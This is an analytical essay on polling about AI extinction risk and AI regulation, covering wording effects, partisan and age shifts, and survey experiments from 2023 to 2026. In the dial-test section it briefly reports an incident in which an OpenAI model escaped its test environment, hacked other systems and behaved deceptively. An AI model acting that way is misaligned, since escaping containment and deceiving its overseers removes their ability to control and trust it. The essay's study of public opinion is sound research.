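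The warnings of 2023 and 2026 appear to have had similar effects on these two measures. If the public had grown used to warnings, those of 2026 should have moved opinion less, but those of 2023 moved everyday worry so little that the later effect could hardly have been smaller.

The earlier rise in pessimism has a more ordinary explanation in worries about jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. Among people with jobs, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete fell from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. Gallup found the same small dip and larger rise among workers, which strengthens the case that jobs lay behind the pessimism of that year. The share who thought the people and organisations leading AI's development did not represent their interests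 also rose, from 37% to 47%. People became more pessimistic even though the share who felt that AI affected their daily lives "a lot" stayed at 21%.

### Experiments with warnings

An experiment can separate a warning's effect from that of other news, which polls taken before and after the warning can't do. If researchers randomly choose who reads it, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the warning. An experiment also doesn't require the question to have been asked in earlier years, because it compares groups within one survey.

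In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts people from present problems. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their design and hypotheses in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described harms it does to society now, such as bias, or described its benefits.

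The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks without lowering their concern about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, whatever they had read. The rise in concern about catastrophic risks is the best reason to think that the warnings of 2023 and 2026 changed some people's views, even though the polls can't show it. The greater concern about immediate harms fits Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear what people will do with AI than what AI will do by itself.

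An experiment of this kind probably overstates the effect of real warnings in one way, because the survey puts the headline in front of participants and they answer before its effect can fade or anyone can rebut it. In September 2026, by contrast, the president was publicly dismissing the warnings. It probably also understates the effect, because a few headlines from a researcher are a much weaker stimulus than weeks of coverage in which the heads of the companies agree with the critics. The experiments show that warnings can raise concern about catastrophe, but not how long the effect lasts.

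### October to December 2026

Any lasting effect of the warnings should appear in polls from October onwards. No pollster appears to have repeated the Politico or Quinnipiac question on human survival by early December, so the most direct test is missing. Questions about the pace of AI development are the closest substitute, because several pollsters had asked them earlier in the year.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll on 8 October, a month after Coxon's resignation, in which 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The January figures below are from Fox News, as Draeger reports them, and the May figure is from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

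| Date in 2026 | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News (voters) | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| February | Pew | 63% | about a fifth | – |
| May | YouGov for The Economist | 71% | – | – |
| October | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

A dash marks a figure that the cited report does not give. The three pollsters' results already differed by 12 points before the warnings, and the October figure falls between them. There is no sign of a rise, but differences that large could hide one of several points. The question also doesn't measure certainty, so it would miss any increase in certainty among the many people who already thought in spring that AI was moving too fast.

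The AP-NORC poll also suggests that worry about extinction did not displace other worries. About as many adults thought it highly important for the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. In Britain, too, attention returned to familiar subjects in October. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons were not fans of the companies. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that their concerns were chiefly about privacy and trust, and that half of Britons still used AI every week.

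Navigator's question on regulation is one of the few that pollsters asked in similar form before and after September. The two polls were ten months apart, so the warnings are only one of many possible causes of the small rise between them.

The Annenberg Center's repeat respondents are a better baseline because they last answered questions on AI about two months before Coxon resigned. A third survey of the same people would show how many had changed their minds since the summer, and in which direction.

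## How wording changes the answer, and how little priority the issue gets

After the warnings of September 2026, 63% of Americans told Politico's pollster there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. In spring 2026, YouGov's repeated question found 45% concerned. Other questions about the same danger have produced figures as low as 4%. Most of this spread comes from what pollsters asked, and it is much larger than any change in the answers to a single question since 2023.

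The polls vary widely. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a Rethink Priorities survey of 2,444 adults in April 2023 that asked about extinction in three ways. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity "at some point in the future". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the online magazine The Argument, covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *People worry AI could dominate humans* (Verasight, 2025), 1,509 adults rated their concern about "AI dominating humans", which need not mean extinction.

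| What people agreed with or chose | Poll | Interviews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the single likeliest cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 4% |
| Extinction by AI within 10 years is at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 9% |
| AI is among the (up to) three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov | August 2025 | 16% |
| Extinction by AI within 50 years is at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 22% |
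| Extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument | May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | YouGov | February–March 2026 | 41% |
| Extinction by AI is very or somewhat likely, with no time limit | YouGov | April 2023 | 44% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | March–April 2026 | 45% |
| AI is very or somewhat likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 53% |
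| At least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans | Verasight | July–August 2025 | 69% |

The 4%, 9% and 22% in the table all came from the same people in the same survey, so the change in opinion between 2023 and 2026 can't explain the differences between them.

### Lists, time limits and predictions

The lowest figures come from questions that ask people to choose from a list of dangers. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 US adult citizens to choose up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). AI was chosen by 16%. The share choosing AI runs from 9% to 16% across Western countries, so Americans are at the top of the range.

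Respondents could choose up to three causes, so a person could think AI quite likely to cause extinction and still leave it out because nuclear war, climate change and disease seemed likelier. But this limit explains only part of AI's low share. The percentages add up to about 208 choices per 100 adults, and 10% of adults answered "don't know", so the rest made about 2.3 choices each. At least three adults in ten must have chosen only one or two causes. Even if everyone who named AI was in that group, about 15% of adults could have added AI without dropping another cause and did not.

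The time limit in a question also affects the answer. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. YouGov's question that month set no limit, and 44% thought extinction very or somewhat likely. Elsey and Moss point out that some of those people may have had the very distant future in mind. The answer scales also differed. Someone who saw a small chance could choose "slightly likely" in the Rethink Priorities poll, which did not count towards the 22%, but might have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's, which did count towards the 44%.

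The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll has a different weakness. Respondents rated five predictions about AI, and majorities called every one of them likely:

- AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can (64%).
- AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it (63%).
- AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence (61%).
- AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change (60%).
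- AI will destroy humanity (53%).

The second and third predictions are hard to reconcile, yet at least 24% of adults must have called both likely, since 63% and 61% add up to 124%. The prediction was that AI would escape human control by becoming "so intellectually advanced", so these respondents probably weren't imagining a machine that escapes without being smarter than people. Many respondents were probably inclined to call any plausible-sounding prediction likely.

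The question just before these asked whether AI would have a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on humanity, and 47% answered "mostly negative". So at least 6% of adults said AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't say its effect would be mostly negative. Their answers can't have been considered forecasts of extinction.

Yahoo/YouGov also offered no "not sure" answer on the predictions. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% were not sure whether they were concerned about extinction, and concern among everyone else was within 2 points of the 53% who thought extinction likely in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. The missing option could explain the whole gap between the two polls, though one asked about likelihood and the other about concern. It can't explain why only 27% thought extinction likely in The Argument's poll. The Argument polled registered voters instead of all adults, but that difference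 is too small to halve the figure, so the wording or the answer options must have mattered.

Questions that don't mention extinction can be just as sensitive to wording. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm, and 19% equal amounts. Among people who took a side, 82% were pessimists in the first poll and 39% in the second. Elsey and Moss note that Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and that the Rethink Priorities question offered more gradations of good and harm. Gallup's figures that May were almost identical to Monmouth's, so the Rethink Priorities result looks like the outlier. Its respondents came from the online platform Prolific, and even after adjustment they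 may have been keener on AI than the public.

### What "concerned about the possibility" measures

YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are "about the possibility" of AI ending the human race. This question mixes how likely people think extinction is with how terrible they think it would be. Elsey and Moss add that people may also be reporting how anxious they feel about it.

A simple model shows what the mixture does. Call the probability that a person gives to extinction *p* and the badness of extinction *b*, and suppose the person answers "concerned" whenever

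*p* × *b* > *t*,

where *t* is the level at which something starts to bother them. Because *b* is enormous, even a small *p* can be enough. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sensibly be very concerned. So the 45% who are concerned are not 45% who expect extinction.

Under this model, the question could also hide habituation. A person whose estimate falls from 30% to 10% may still be above the threshold and give the same answer, so the total changes only when people cross the threshold. YouGov's series must pick up some changes in opinion, however, since it fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024 before recovering.

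Probability seems to matter to most respondents when they say whether they are concerned about extinction. Only 13% put the chance of extinction at zero in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, so if any chance were enough to concern people, up to 87% could have told YouGov they were concerned. In the second of YouGov's April 2023 polls, 46% did. In the same poll, 44% thought extinction was likely, which suggests that respondents hardly distinguished the two questions.

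Rethink Priorities asked separately about the likelihood of extinction from AI and about daily worry over AI. Fewer than 10% worried a lot or more, so most of YouGov's 46% probably do not worry much about AI from day to day. Elsey and Moss caution that they had no comparable figure for other issues, and few people may worry every day about nuclear war either.

People's limited worry about AI had more to do with its general effects than with extinction. Rethink Priorities (2023) compared people alike in age, education, party and other traits, and found that expecting more harm than good from AI predicted worry better than expecting extinction did. One explanation offered in the report is that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity. Another is that "more harm than good" covers every complaint about AI, including extinction, so it should predict worry better.

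In a YouGov survey, 41% said they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, which is another sign that people answer loosely. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and 55% named nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction in the August 2025 list. If respondents had counted every technology, the share concerned about "a technology" should have been well above the figure for AI. They were probably thinking of the phones, social media and AI that filled the rest of the survey.

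### How little priority AI gets

People can say they are concerned about every issue, but they have to choose when asked which issues matter most. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI among their top two.

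These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. As a share of the 27% who expected extinction, that is

2 / 27 ≈ 7%,

compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, since the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, expecting AI to wipe out humanity would make a voter only slightly more likely to treat it as a leading issue. The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter could rank AI third. But people who took the forecast literally would presumably rank it above prices or immigration.

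Open questions produce even lower figures. Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets people answer in their own words. In its results table, *Most Important Problem*, the category closest to AI is the advancement of computers and technology, which drew less than 0.5% of answers from May to July 2026 and 1% in August and September.

The table's last poll began on 1 September, a week before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the table can't show whether the warnings made AI a higher priority for the public. The small rise between July and August could easily be due to chance. If each poll had about a thousand respondents, the margin of error for a change between two polls is roughly 1 point for percentages this low.

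AI also ranks low on longer lists of issues. Gizmodo reports that it ranked 29th of 39 issues in 2026 polling by Blue Rose Research, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

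AI ranks low partly because issue lists divide up people's problems. A voter who fears losing a job to AI may choose jobs or the economy as the top issue. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, and 79% of its respondents worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of whole industries. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly think the public sees AI as one of a wider set of pressures on ordinary life. AI's rank therefore understates how much people care about its effects on work. This doesn't explain why so few people prioritise extinction, because voters who feared that would have no better option on the list than AI.

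### Whether the answers reflect real beliefs

Sceptics regard poll answers about AI extinction as nearly meaningless. They argue that most people have never thought about the subject and make up an answer when a pollster asks, that a slightly different question would get a different answer, and that neither answer would affect how people vote or act. Elsey and Moss call such answers "pseudo-opinions", and in 2023 they wanted further research on whether their own questions had avoided them.

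There is strong evidence that many people answer casually. The best example is the contradictory predictions in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey also suggests this, since a majority of adults were concerned about AI's long-term effects on society but only about half had thought about them with some frequency.

Wording swayed people more on a particular bill they had not read than on a general wish to slow AI down. In the California dispute over SB 1047, support differed by more than 30 points between pollsters who described the bill differently. But YouGov's second poll of April 2023 found little difference when it split its sample into three and varied a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 58% with no background, 61% when the question mentioned the open letter's supporters, and 60% when it also included a statement of opposition.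 Rethink Priorities also gave its respondents a short counterargument, and 51% still supported a pause while 25% opposed it.

Opinions made up on the spot should also change at random from one interview to the next. The Annenberg Center asked a group of people the same questions twice in 2026, about four months apart. Their two answers on AI's likely impact on the country over the next 10 years had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. These general views of AI were about as stable as the same people's answers to a factual question, how often they used AI, which had a correlation of 0.66. The 0.64 figure covers only the 1,089 people with usable answers in both waves, which probably leaves out most of those who were unsure. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, where answers may be less stable.

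The sceptics' claim about votes has the most support, since hardly anyone ranks AI among their top issues. But low priority does not show that the belief is unreal, because people may hold it without acting on it until something makes it vivid. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with Roe v. Wade, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights. He argued that ending it was unpopular, but that polls did not show how badly this would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it had happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, feared that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters.

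Some evidence supports them. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letter, the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to AI chatbots. Annenberg's respondents turned sharply against data centers in their own areas within four months, while their view of AI's effect on the country barely changed. The Argument found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, with the exceptions of software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most widely used.

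In each of these cases, though, people reacted to something near at hand, and none involved extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) had the least in every demographic group. The researchers wrote the paper to win public support for policies against AI risks, including extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that result. They attribute it partly to people's tendency to avoid thinking about death, and partly to people having no personal experience they could relate to an AI takeover. They did not test those explanations in the message experiment.

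The comparison with Roe v. Wade is weakest here. Abortion had divided the parties for decades, and the court's decision changed what women could legally do that year. Extinction itself could not change public opinion, because no one would survive it, but a smaller disaster might make the risk vivid, as Hiroshima did for nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, was able to move the public because viewers had seen pictures of bombed cities and many remembered the Second World War. No comparable event has happened with AI. If one does, the polls give some reason to expect that AI will become a higher priority, but the public may demand protection for jobs or children before it demands action on extinction risk.

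### Why only a repeated question can show erosion

Combining figures from different questions can produce false trends in either direction. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov found 53% calling the end of humanity likely, and The Argument found 27% about seven months later. Charted together, these figures would suggest that the belief had halved, as if people had become habituated to the risk. A chart running from the 22% found in April 2023 to the 53% in October 2025 would instead suggest that the belief had more than doubled. YouGov's repeated question stayed between 36% and 46% from April 2023 to spring 2026, so it showed no change close to either size.

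Casual answers that inflate every wave equally don't affect the comparison between waves, but they make the result harder to interpret. If a large share of respondents are just expressing a mood about AI, a steady 45% shows that the mood has held, but is weaker evidence of whether anyone has reconsidered the risk. Casual answers also make real changes look smaller. If a third of respondents answered at random in every wave, a 9-point fall in concern among the rest would appear as a 6-point fall in the total.

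AI risk was already a low priority in early 2023, so its low priority since then doesn't by itself show that people got used to the danger. In April 2023, weeks after GPT-4 and the open letter, most people worried little about AI in daily life, and only 4% considered it the most likely cause of extinction. The only sign of change since then is AI's rise in Blue Rose Research's issue rankings.

People could still become habituated, thinking about AI less while continuing to tell pollsters they are concerned. A monthly priority question like Gallup's would be the natural way to detect this, but the share naming AI is 1% or lower, so it can barely fall.

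## Changes by party and age hidden in the totals

Pew's national figure for general concern was 52% in August 2023 and 52% in June 2026. An unchanged total shows only that the rises and falls inside it balanced. The change in a total is the sum of each group's change, *d*, multiplied by the group's share of the population, *w*:

change in total = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …

If two parties each make up half the public, and concern rises by 10 points in one and falls by 10 in the other, the total does not move. Pew Research Center has a real case almost this neat. The share of adults with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in 2024 and 59% in February 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 60% to 53%, and among Democrats it rose from 59% to 65%. Counting each party as half of adults, as Pew's practice of including independents who lean towards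 a party roughly allows,

0.5 × (−7) + 0.5 × 6 = −0.5,

which disappears in rounding. The parties were one point apart in 2024 and twelve points apart two years later.

### From a Republican worry to a Democratic one

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. According to Tech Brew (2025), a technology newsletter, the share of Republicans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was about 15 points higher than the share of Democrats in 2021 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the Republican share then fell 9 points by June 2025, while the Democratic share rose from 46% to 51%. Weighted equally, these changes average to a 2-point fall, which matches the fall in Pew's total from 52% to 50%. That fall was too small to distinguish from chance, but each party's change was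 larger than the roughly 3.6 points that sampling error could explain in half of a Pew sample.

Concern about AI was less partisan in mid-2025 than at any earlier point in Pew's series. Similarly, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes decision-making tools and its own surveys, found in data from October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. All the traits in its statistical model together explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people.

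Pew's article on its June 2026 wave gives figures by age but not by party, so the later party figures have to come from other questions. Two of these are about the pace of AI development. YouGov (2026) asked one in early May, and a second article, YouGov (2026), covers the other, from the end of that month.

| Interviews | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | more concerned than excited (Pew) | 31% | about 46% |
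| July–August 2023 | more concerned than excited (Pew) | 46% | 59% |
| June 2025 | more concerned than excited (Pew) | 51% | 50% |
| February–March 2026 | concerned that "a technology" will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% | 37% |
| 9–11 May 2026 | AI is moving too fast (YouGov) | 77% | 68% |
| 29 May–1 June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% |
| 18–21 September 2026 | the risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |
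| 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | about 75% | about 50% |

The questions in the table differ, so it does not show a trend. But the two questions about pace, one asked before the summer and one after, are worded similarly, and the gap between the parties grew from 5 points in YouGov's second poll to about 25 in the poll that Ortutay and Sanders report. Republican responses differed by 16 points between the two polls, while Democratic responses barely changed. Different panels could account for some of this, but they are unlikely to explain such an uneven change.

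Opinion on YouGov's extinction question has divided the other way. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose 19 points among liberals, to 61%, and fell 1 point among conservatives, to 44% (YouGov). If each wave had about 300 people in each group, the margin of error for the 20-point change in the gap between them would be about 14.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Liberals and conservatives are further apart than Democrats and Republicans usually are, because the comparison leaves out moderates.

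YouGov's national figure for spring 2026 was about the same as in 2023. Unless concern had fallen sharply among people who are neither liberal nor conservative, much of the liberal rise must have come after the spring, or sampling error has exaggerated it.

The parties were not yet divided in July 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told AIPI that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

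### The party in power

One explanation is that people worry more about a technology when the other party is in charge of it. The best evidence is that between 2024 and 2026, the share who doubted the government as a regulator of AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats (Pew Research Center). Democrats did not distrust all regulators. In March 2025, 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

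This explanation works less well for worry about AI itself. It fits the fact that Republicans were more worried than Democrats under President Biden, and that this gap had disappeared by June 2025, five months into President Trump's second term. But by then Democrats should have been clearly more worried than Republicans, and the two parties were level. It also can't explain why liberals and conservatives were equally concerned about extinction in 2023.

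The president's statements may matter more than his party. Trump has argued against slowing AI because China might gain an advantage. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's September finding that Trump's voters in particular prioritize keeping ahead of other countries. Someone who accepts that AI is dangerous can still call its pace about right if slowing down would let China take the lead, so disagreement about China may explain part of the 25-point gap on pace. It can't explain the whole gap, because YouGov's question on how serious the risks are doesn't mention a rival and has a 24-point gap.

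### Trust in the companies

Distrust of the companies is a weaker candidate. It is widespread, with 74% of adults telling Quinnipiac University in September 2026 that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Democrats' growing doubts about the companies do run alongside their growing worry, but each could simply be an expression of the other. And the Republican trend doesn't fit. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans were still the most trusting. If distrust drove worry, Republican worry should have risen this year too. (The drop is about as large as its margin of error, so this is not a strong objection.)

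### Who delivers the warning

A warning's effect also depends on who gives it. The evidence comes from a small set of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions to a script as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

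The first script told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the companies that build the technology, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious removed the three men and added an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect, and that participants went from seeing the risks as conjecture in July to seeing them as real in August.

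This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't come from an experiment. The summary gives no numbers or group sizes. The August script also differed in other ways, acknowledging that the danger sounds like Hollywood and replacing a claim that AI makes people "dumber" with one that it is dehumanizing. Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules, and it judged the opposing script weak.

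Still, the July result amounts to a prediction. Weeks later the heads of the same companies publicly called for a slowdown, and the polls that followed found Democrats far more alarmed than Republicans. Because the president was contradicting the warnings at the same time, the effect of who gave them can't be separated from the effect of his rebuttal. The August result suggests the partisan gap is not fixed, because conservatives did respond to an event.

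### Whether support for regulation has divided as much

Democrats support AI regulation more than Republicans do, but the parties have not diverged on it as they have on worry about AI. According to Annenberg's topline report, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats between early spring and summer 2026, and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Both changes are within sampling error, and the gap between the parties, if anything, narrowed slightly, from 24 points to 22. Among the local officials whom Hatz and colleagues surveyed, the party gap on whether government should regulate AI halved from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023.

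The partisan gap in Annenberg's survey probably overstates the disagreement about rules, because Democrats who answer "too little" are partly judging an administration they oppose. Republicans may also dislike regulation in the abstract. In the dial tests, conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and were warmer to specific measures than to "more regulation". Participants backed all six measures, including an emergency "kill switch" and mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them.

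Democrats and Republicans still agreed after the September warnings, at least on broad aims. In the AP-NORC poll, most Democrats and most Republicans thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Its release does not break that figure down by party, but if Republicans are 32% of adults, at least 56% of them supported the standards. That would be the share if all of the 14% who did not support the standards were Republicans.

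Voters do not yet clearly favor either party on AI. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found a wider Democratic lead in late September, 42% to 29%. But Democrats also led by 12 points in voting intentions for the House in that poll, so their lead on AI may only reflect their general advantage. Voters were also much less likely to pick a party on AI, where 29% named neither, than on immigration (9%) or the economy (10%). In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI.

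### Young adults

Age hides an even larger movement than party does. Pew Research Center gives these shares of people more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
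| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

Between 2023 and 2026 concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The four age groups are roughly 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of adults, which gives

0.20 × 13 + 0.33 × 3 + 0.24 × (−12) + 0.23 × (−2) ≈ 0.3.

Pew's total levelled off because two large changes offset each other. Pew's article focuses on young people, but the fall among people in their fifties and early sixties is about as large, and that fall is what we would expect if people were getting used to AI.

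Gallup's national totals also hide differences by age. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise in 2026 was the largest of any age group, but the share had already risen 9 points in 2025, when the national figure stayed at 31%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the nearly unchanged national share between 2023 and 2026 implies that the share among adults 30 and over fell from about 42.5% to 37%. Older adults therefore kept some of the 2024 decline, which the rebound in the national total hides.

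Concern about jobs is the obvious reason for the difference. In Gallup's polls, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share who expect it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%.

Young adults' greater pessimism about AI is hard to reconcile with the idea that people get used to AI by using it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Within a single poll, heavy users are less pessimistic. In Annenberg's summer wave, 29% of them expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. If use were the only factor, those rates would put the negative share at about 38% among under-30s and 42% among people over 65. The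 actual shares were 47% and 30%, so something about being young outweighs whatever calming effect use has.

Part of the rise in concern among under-30s may come from new people entering the group, since about two-fifths of the under-30s of 2026 were still minors at the time of Pew's first wave in 2021. Young people are also not more worried than older people on every question. In YouGov's poll of early May, 64% of under-30s thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. The AP-NORC poll in September, however, found more concern among under-30s than among people aged 60 and over.

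Young adults also lean Democratic, so the increases in worry among the young and among Democrats partly reflect the same people. Pew reports the two breakdowns separately, so its figures don't show whether young Republicans have also become more worried. If they have, the party gap could narrow again as younger adults replace the older, less worried members of both parties.
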